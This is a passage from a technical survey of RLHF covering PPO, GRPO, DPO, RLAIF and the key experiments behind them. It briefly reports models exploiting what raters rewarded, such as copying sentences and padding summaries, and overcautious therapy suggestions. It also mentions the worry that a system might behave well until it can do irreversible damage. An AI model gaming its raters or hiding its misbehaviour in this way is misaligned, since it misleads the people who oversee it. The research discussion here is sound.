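where V is the value network's prediction and r_t is any reward or penalty received at that token. The advantage adds up this change and the later ones, with less weight on those further away:

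A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

If λ is 0, the advantage depends only on the immediate change in the prediction. If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward received from that token on minus the reward predicted before it. Values of λ between 0 and 1 combine the two. This method is called *generalized advantage estimation*, and InstructGPT used it without discounting later rewards.

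The basic policy gradient update changes the model's weights in proportion to

A_t × ∇ ln π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens).

The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the token more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Sampling is expensive, so it is tempting to take many steps on the same batch of replies. Schulman and colleagues found that this often leads to destructively large updates. The batch describes how an older version of the policy behaved, and becomes less informative with each step. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises

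min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A].

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the stated range with the nearest endpoint. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective only up to 0.12. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.08.

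Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets training correct a probability that has moved in the wrong direction. If the token had a positive advantage but its probability has fallen to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller, so training still pushes the probability back up.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, largely because one robot did far worse than random. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so these results are weak evidence of how much clipping matters for a language model that is already competent.

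In RLHF, the clip and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to an earlier version. The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. That version changes every round, so small permitted steps could add up to a very large change over 500 rounds. The KL penalty discourages this drift by always comparing the policy with the same frozen reference model.

### Four models in memory

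PPO for a language model needs at least four models at once. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the usual arrangement.

| Model | Starts as | Changes during PPO? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Writes the replies |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | Provides the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | Trained reward model | No | Scores finished replies |
| Value network | Trained reward model | Yes | Predicts the reward of unfinished replies |

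*HybridFlow* (2024) lists six operations in each round. The policy first generates replies, then the reward model, reference model and value network each process them, and finally the policy and value network are updated. Text generation and training suit different hardware arrangements, so the policy's weights have to be moved between them. For a policy with 70 billion parameters, this means transferring 140 gigabytes every round, which can take over a third of the round's time if the two stages run on separate devices.

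Models being trained take far more memory than frozen ones, because training also stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one. Two models of each kind need 40 bytes per parameter in total, or about 280 gigabytes if all four have 7 billion parameters. The value network accounts for 126 of those gigabytes.

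### The pretraining term

After PPO, early InstructGPT models were worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. Researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing in the kind of training GPT-3 had received originally. The full objective for InstructGPT was

E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(text)],

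where the last average is over passages from GPT-3's original training data. That term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many passages as PPO replies, or about two million.

The pretraining term helped more on some tasks than others. On French-to-English translation without examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 38.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. PPO alone reduced this to 24.2, and adding the pretraining term brought it back to 34.3. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone scored 13.1, and PPO with the pretraining term scored 15.2. The SFT model scored only 15.8 on DROP, so most of that loss also occurred without reinforcement learning.

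Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not remove the losses on DROP and another reading test, and it reduced the reward considerably. The researchers tried this on the smallest model, using the original GPT-3 as the reference and raising β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The KL penalty applies only to what the policy writes in response to the training prompts, so it probably did little to protect abilities that those prompts seldom required. Random passages from the original data cover a much wider range.

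### Training without a value network

The value network is expensive, and a policy gradient can do without it. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, needs only a reward and some baseline to compare it with. For language models, researchers can treat the whole reply as one action and update the policy in proportion to

(reward − baseline) × ∇ ln π(reply | prompt).

REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, obtains the baseline by sampling several replies to the same prompt. Each reply's baseline is the average reward of the others. If four replies to the career prompt score 0, 1, 1 and 2, the best one has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of 1.33. The worst has an advantage of −1.33, and the two in the middle have 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another version of Lambert's textbook, explains that leaving a reply out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased,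 meaning correct on average.

*Back to Basics* (2024) compared these methods directly and found that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, on every combination of dataset and base model tested. RLOO beat both PPO and DPO throughout. The paper argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for a model that has already been pretrained. Its results also suggest that estimating a separate advantage for every token adds little here, since treating the reply as a single action did no harm. This is good evidence for those datasets, but Lambert cautions in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that many of these algorithms can be tuned to suit a particular task.

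Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also samples a group of replies to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

For rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) version, the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective instead of a deduction from the reward.

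Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.99, 1, 1 and 1.01 the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the rewards come from a noisy reward model, a meaningless difference can therefore move the policy as much as a real one. If all the rewards are equal, the group provides no signal.

GRPO also gives every token in a reply the same credit, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows. If a list of career ideas scores well despite repeating one of them, training makes the repetition more likely along with the rest of the list.

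How much memory GRPO saves over PPO depends on the set-up. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* puts GRPO at 20 bytes per parameter, half the figure for PPO, but counts only a policy and a reference model. Adding a frozen reward model of the same size brings GRPO to 22 bytes, which is still a large saving. InstructGPT would have saved much less, because its value network had 6 billion parameters against the largest policy's 175 billion. By the same arithmetic, the value network took up only about 3% of the memory. GRPO also takes more computation to generate text, since it needs several replies to every prompt.

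### Algorithms in use in 2026

GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason through problems in long written steps. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a turning point for this kind of training. Much of the work since then modifies GRPO. Lambert's chapter covers PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO and the newer GSPO and CISPO. *APPO* (2026) describes several other methods now used for comparison, including REINFORCE++, which adds token-level KL penalties and reward normalisation to REINFORCE, and DAPO, a training system from ByteDance.

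Some of these changes address instability. *GVPO++* (2026) traces GRPO's instability to the probability ratio ρ, which can become arbitrarily large. The clip doesn't limit the effect of a large ratio when the advantage is negative. If a bad token's probability has tripled since the policy sampled it, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the resulting update can be very large. CISPO, which the company MiniMax developed for its M1 model, limits the ratio itself.

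These papers show what researchers publish and test against. The RLHF Book notes that companies often keep their best methods to themselves, so the papers are a less reliable guide to the largest commercial models.

Much of this newer work isn't strictly RLHF. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution, replaces the reward model. The RLHF Book describes current post-training as combining SFT, preference training such as RLHF, and RLVR. RLHF and RLVR can use the same algorithms, but their objectives often differ. Lambert reports that many RLVR projects switch off the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, is one example.

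Removing the penalty makes more sense there than in RLHF. A check against a known answer stays just as accurate as the policy's writing changes, so the policy has less need to stay near the reference model. The policy can still lose variety, because without the penalty any policy that always passes the check is optimal, including one that solves each problem the same way every time.

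## The evidence that made RLHF the default

OpenAI began training language models on human comparisons well before InstructGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a happy or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Raters saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

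The style tasks needed little data. After training on 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness, and training on 20,000 comparisons did no better. The researchers also trained a model using an automatic measure of happiness, a classifier trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Raters preferred the text of the model trained on human choices to that model's text 77% of the time.

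For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 labels and got a stranger result. The table gives the share of contests that the RLHF model won.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

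The model's summaries beat human-written ones almost every time but lost to those of a program that copies the opening of the text. The model had also learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble.

Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. Accuracy doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking only for copying because it is quick. On Reddit summaries, raters made the same choice as the researchers only 46% of the time, where guessing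 would give 25%. In both these and the later experiments, win rates measure what raters reward, which may not be what the researchers wanted.

### Better raters, better summaries

Much of the same team tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), with larger models and far more attention to the raters. The researchers trained the raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each seemed to mean without having seen the original post. On a sample of comparisons between two summaries, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

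The task was to summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. In one post, a nervous man asks for tips on his first ever date, a cycling trip to the beach. The supervised model's summary mentions a date at the beach but leaves out that it is his first. The RLHF model's summary includes the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips.

In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to those written by the original posters. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Length accounted for some of the RLHF models' advantage, because they had learned to write longer summaries and raters liked them. Correcting for length lowered the RLHF models' scores by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the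 same size.

The experiment also showed that ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, matched raters' judgments poorly. ROUGE scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. It matched raters on about 57% of comparisons between supervised summaries. On comparisons between RLHF summaries, which were better, the figure fell to about 50%, the same as chance.

The comparison was unfair to the supervised models, however, because they imitated summaries that Reddit users had written quickly, while the RLHF models learned from thousands of hours of careful paid judgement. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have meant paying people to spend a similar amount of time writing excellent summaries, then training a model on those, but say they could not afford it.

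### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to the full range of prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted. In their best-known result, raters preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

GPT-3 is a weak baseline here because nobody had trained it to treat a prompt as an instruction. When the researchers put a few worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, and InstructGPT beat the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Those collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up about 18% of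 what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The most informative comparison is with the SFT model from the first stage of InstructGPT's own training, because the two have the same base model and demonstrations. Raters preferred InstructGPT's output in 73% of those comparisons. Raters who had supplied no training data showed similar preferences, so the model hadn't merely learned one group's tastes. The results also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

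Results on other measures were mixed. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT's replies included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt requested a respectful reply, about as many without that request, and far more when the prompt requested a toxic one. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. One would expect these results from a model that had become better at following instructions of any kind.

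The model had also learned some of its raters' habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told raters to reward humility.

### An assistant with fresh feedback every week

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic published a similar system built for conversation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at every turn. In some conversations, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

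Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame their method of collecting data. Raters always continued a hostile conversation from the worse reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

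Unlike OpenAI, the team retrained its reward model and policy about once a week for roughly five weeks, each time adding comparisons of the latest policies' replies. To test whether this helped, the team trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. For the first policy, all the comparisons were between replies from the initial model. For the second, a third were of that kind, a third were between replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third were between replies from the weekly RLHF models. Raters clearly preferred the second policy.

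The gain therefore didn't come from having more data. It may not all have come from the weekly updates either, since a third of the mixture came from the reward model's picks and the raters had probably improved as the project went on.

In a separate test, raters preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the test wasn't adversarial and may not represent real tasks.

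They also found that, for much of a training run, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each, and one of them scores 1 point more. Raising the better reply's probability to 0.55 adds 0.05 to the expected reward, at a divergence of 0.005 nats. Raising it to 0.60 doubles the gain to 0.10 but quadruples the divergence to 0.020 nats.

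Divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the starting model, so it grows with the square of a small change. Reward grows in direct proportion to the change, because nobody had yet optimised the starting model for it. The argument holds only while the changes are small. Bai and colleagues conclude that most of RLHF stays in that range, and they speculate that training there narrows the model to behaviour it already had, without teaching it new skills.

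### The alignment tax

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on translation and reading comprehension, which raised the worry that aligning a model would always make it less capable. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a large loss of capability, or "alignment tax", would give developers a reason to use unaligned models. Adding ordinary text prediction to the training recovered only part of InstructGPT's losses, although it raised the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage.

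Bai and colleagues reported a more favourable result. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, the small models did worse on standard tests, but the two largest did better on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The pattern was the same for models already fine-tuned on Python code. Training them on conversational feedback, which contained almost no code, made the large ones better at writing short programs.

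They summed this up as "essentially no cost to performance", which goes too far. Their tests didn't include translation or DROP, where InstructGPT's performance had dropped most. They presented multiple-choice questions in a format that favours large models, and almost all their feedback concerned replies from the largest model, which may have disadvantaged the small ones. The gains were also modest. On the programming test, putting a couple of examples in the base code model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF, which suggests that RLHF mostly made existing ability easier to bring out.

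### Christiano's case for building it

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI came to think that RLHF had done more harm than good. Christiano, who had co-written the 2017 paper and all three OpenAI papers on language models, replied to them in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

Christiano argues that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it on those judgements. Simple versions will have problems and may fail altogether, because consequences can be too hard to judge and a system might behave well until it can do irreversible damage. But more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought even this kind of learning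 was impractical.

The basic version therefore had to be built first. It is hard to interest people in fixing a speculative flaw in RLHF before anyone has built RLHF or seen the flaw. A working system also shows what goes wrong better than arguments do. Christiano nevertheless rejects any "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. A project that improves RLHF needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure, such as wrong answers in areas where human judges can't easily check them.

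Christiano answers several objections in the post, including that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems closer. He replies that RLHF made little difference to profits, that others would have developed it anyway, and that holding back useful products would lead to a more abrupt jump later. He guesses that work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

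Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by removing behaviour that looks bad while leaving bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that they can also deliberately use weak raters, then have stronger ones check the results. The 2019 summaries support this reply, since training on those raters' choices exposed a gap between what the raters rewarded and what the researchers wanted.

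Critics also fear that RLHF gives developers a false sense of security, so that they patch the symptoms and never look for a deeper fix. Christiano thinks that without RLHF they would patch the symptoms by cruder means. This is a judgement about how companies behave, and he gives no data for it in the post.

### How much was due to RLHF?

The reply about profits depends on the claim that "imitation learning works nearly as well". In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had affected AI development as much as about $10 billion of investment would, and credited most of that effect to RLHF.

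Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was a standalone conversational product anyone could easily try, and that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The $10 billion was less contentious than it sounded, because Habryka was counting it against total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, and Christiano was content with an increase of 2% to 5%.

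Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (which had gone through RLHF) and text-davinci-002 (which had not). The difference between them seemed real but modest. The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI had also used human judgements to train text-davinci-002, fine-tuning it on model outputs that human reviewers rated highly. The two models may also have differed in their other training data.

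Habryka thought that good dialogues would be much harder to produce than comparisons, and would give less control over things like controversial remarks, which had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots. Habryka later cited Sydney, the Bing chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023, which became notorious for hostility towards users. One commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF could determine whether a chatbot is viable as a product, but a guess about one chatbot is weak evidence. A better argument for RLHF from the same discussion was that average scores on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to provoke it.

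A few months later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how far imitation could go with very little data. They fine-tuned LLaMa, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts paired with replies, without using comparisons or reinforcement learning. They selected 750 of these pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers then judged the resulting model, LIMA, against other assistants on 300 prompts.

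| Opponent | LIMA's reply better or as good |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (text-davinci-003) | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

Zhou and colleagues infer that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples, which supports the hypothesis.

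The experiment is a weak test of RLHF. The percentages count ties, so GPT-4's reply was better 57% of the time. None of the RLHF models in the comparison was built on LLaMa, and Zhou and colleagues didn't apply RLHF to LLaMa, so their results can't show how much it would have added. The people who wrote the test prompts had also been in close contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

LIMA did worst where Habryka expected imitation to struggle. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. But its training set contained only 13 examples of how to handle such requests, so more demonstrations might have helped.

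InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its own SFT model is the cleanest of these comparisons, and it suggests that "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation works. But InstructGPT was also trained with rankings for another 33,000 prompts and used about twelve times as much training compute. The result shows that RLHF improved on the demonstrations OpenAI had, but not that it would have beaten demonstrations if OpenAI had spent the whole budget on them.

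### Why developers adopted it

Developers could find RLHF attractive without settling that question. If customers prefer a 1.3-billion-parameter model's replies to those of a 175-billion-parameter model, the developer can offer a better product that is also much cheaper to run. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

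RLHF also took far less computing than training the base model. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), while GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Comparisons are quick to collect too, because each ranking yields many at once, whereas writing one good reply can take a long time. The work was still considerable for a smaller laboratory. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a model of 6.7 billion parameters, as well as thousands of hours of rating.

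The same procedure also worked for very different goals. Researchers could change the raters' instructions, rather than design a new reward, to get cheerful stories, short summaries, replies that followed instructions or polite refusals. Bai and colleagues trained one large reward model on both summaries and conversations, and it was as accurate on each as a specialised model. Goals can conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness did, but larger reward models handled the mixture better.

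ChatGPT followed, and UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. This gave competitors a reason to copy OpenAI's recipe even if Christiano was right about the causes, because they could see that the whole recipe worked but had no easy way to find out which part they could leave out. By April 2023, two of the four leading assistants that Zhou and colleagues compared with LIMA, DaVinci003 and GPT-4, had been trained with RLHF, and a third, Claude, had been trained with a variant in which an AI model supplies the feedback.

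## Replacing the reinforcement learning, the human raters or the reward model

The variant of RLHF behind Claude kept the training loop and changed who made the comparisons. Researchers have also found ways to do without the reinforcement learning or the reward model. Each substitute is cheaper or more reliable than the part it replaces but loses something that part provided. By 2026, developers were combining several of them in one pipeline.

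### Training on comparisons directly

PPO is the most troublesome part of the classic recipe. It keeps four models in memory, and the policy has to write new text in every round. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed that the policy can learn from comparisons without any of this. Their derivation starts from the best policy under the KL penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

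The sum Z makes this impractical to compute, but the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Two replies to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels. If w is the reply a person chose and l is the one they rejected, the predicted probability of that choice is

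P(w preferred) = σ(β ln(π*(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β ln(π*(l|x)/π_ref(l|x))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The career example confirms this. With β = 1, the best policy raised the excellent reply's probability from 0.1 to 0.37 and the decent reply's from 0.2 to 0.27. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 1.3 and 0.3, and their difference of 1 equals the gap between the two rewards.

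Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the policy being trained, π, in the place of π* and adjusts it until it predicts people's choices well:

loss = −Σ ln σ(β [ln(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − ln(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x))]).

This is the loss Christiano and colleagues used to fit a reward model, except that the "reward" is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a reply and the reference model's. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every predicted preference probability is 0.5 and the loss per comparison is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the chosen reply's probability and halves the rejected one's, the term inside σ becomes 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. The gradient is larger for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, so training concentrates on those.

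DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, so it takes about half as much memory as PPO if all the models are the same size. A developer can also compute the reference probabilities in advance and then unload the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit summarising task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's. Results like these were enough to make DPO popular, because many smaller laboratories had the hardware for it but not for PPO.

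### DPO against PPO

The derivation shows that DPO and classic RLHF reach the same optimum if the comparisons cover every possible reply and training finds the best solution. Real datasets contain only a few replies per prompt, and the two methods treat replies missing from the data differently.

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies in a pair change relative to each other. For example, suppose the reference model gives a vague reply with probability 0.7, a decent one with 0.2 and a nonsensical one with 0.1, and the only comparison in the data favours the decent reply over the vague one. A policy with probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89 has a lower loss than the reference model, because the decent reply has become half as likely while the vague one has become 70 times less likely. The nonsensical reply isn't in the comparison, so the loss doesn't penalise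 the policy for giving it most of the time. PPO would sample the nonsensical reply, score it with the reward model and apply a KL penalty. This protection is imperfect, because the reward model may also misjudge nonsense.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Every policy that classic RLHF could reach from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that classic RLHF would avoid. In their experiments, DPO did worse when the dataset's replies differed from what the model itself would write, and fine-tuning the model on those replies first reduced the problem.

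DPO also has a problem when each pair of replies has only one label. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO can then keep lowering its loss by driving the rejected reply's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty that β is supposed to control stops having any effect. They proposed a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap between the two replies instead of an ever larger one. Developers also reduce the problem by stopping DPO early.

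Xu and colleagues found PPO better than DPO on every task they tried, which included dialogue and competitive programming. Their 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems in the CodeContests benchmark when allowed ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,000 attempts. AlphaCode, a specialised system with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4%. But PPO's reward on the programming tasks came from running the code against tests, so those results don't show how PPO performs with a reward model learned from people. PPO also did much better when the researchers used large batches, normalised the advantages and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. PPO may therefore have lost some earlier comparisons because it was badly tuned.

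*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap and is the more useful comparison for ordinary assistants. The researchers started from the same 13-billion-parameter model and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts separately. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. A larger reward model raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points but barely changed the others. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore reasonably spend it on better preference data.

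### Why fresh samples help

The most important difference between PPO and DPO seems to be that PPO learns from replies the current policy has just written. Researchers call this *online* training. DPO in its original form is *offline*, meaning it learns from a fixed set of replies, often written by other models.

The DPO loss can also be applied to replies generated during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the policy write two new replies at each step, asked another language model which was better, and applied the DPO loss to that pair. Human raters preferred the results to those of offline training about two thirds of the time, averaged over DPO and two similar methods.

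*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) more clearly separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of how recent the training data is. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with offline DPO, online DPO, GRPO, and a "semi-online" DPO whose replies came from a copy of the policy that was updated only occasionally. The reward came from an automatic check for mathematics and from a reward model for general instructions. Online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and all of them clearly beat offline DPO. On this evidence, the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning matters less than whether the policy gets feedback on its own recent replies. Semi-online DPO also lets developers generate replies in large, efficient batches with little loss in performance.

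It is less clear why fresh samples help. Better coverage of the replies that the policy moves to during training seems to be at most part of the reason. In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave an offline method the data that an online run had produced, and it still did worse than online training. They also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two replies was preferred but worse at writing good ones, while online training had the opposite effect.

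Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for online training's advantage over offline training in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. For many tasks, a good reply is easier to recognise than to write, so a simple reward model can learn from few comparisons. Online training then searches only among policies that do well according to that reward model, while offline training has to search among far more policies with the same data. If this is right, the advantage should vanish when writing is as easy as judging. When the researchers shortened the summaries to two words, online training no longer helped. The gap between judging and writing originally motivated RLHF, and it may be the best argument for keeping a separate reward model.

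### AI feedback in place of human raters

Human labelling is slow and expensive, and someone has to read every harmful reply to label it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaces human judgements of harmlessness with those of a model applying 16 written principles. The researchers admit they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Under a typical one, the model picks the reply that is less harmful or unethical.

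The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The researchers then ask the same model to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it, and they repeat this several times. For example, if someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model might first recommend an app, then criticise that answer for invading the neighbour's privacy, and then rewrite it as a refusal. SFT on the revisions produces the starting policy for the second stage.

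In the second stage, that policy writes two replies to each prompt. Another model answers a multiple-choice question about which reply better fits a principle, and the probabilities it gives to the two answers become the label. A probability of 80% for the first reply gives the reward model more information than a bare choice would. When the researchers let the labelling model reason in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF.

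Human raters still judged helpfulness. The reward model learned from about 135,000 of their comparisons, along with about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The resulting assistant was more harmless than Anthropic's earlier RLHF models at a similar level of helpfulness, and it explained its objections to harmful requests, which the earlier models had often avoided answering. With too much training, the assistant added stock phrases of reassurance to its replies.

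Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training on a model's comparisons. The best-known head-to-head trial is in *RLAIF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023). They trained two policies from the same SFT model, one using a reward model fitted to human comparisons and the other using one fitted to comparisons by PaLM 2, a large language model. Human raters then judged the outputs.

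| Measure | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons of summaries, raters chose each method's output half the time. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. But a labelling model may favour whichever reply comes first. When the researchers swapped the two replies, the smallest labelling model picked the same position 56% of the time, so they asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers.

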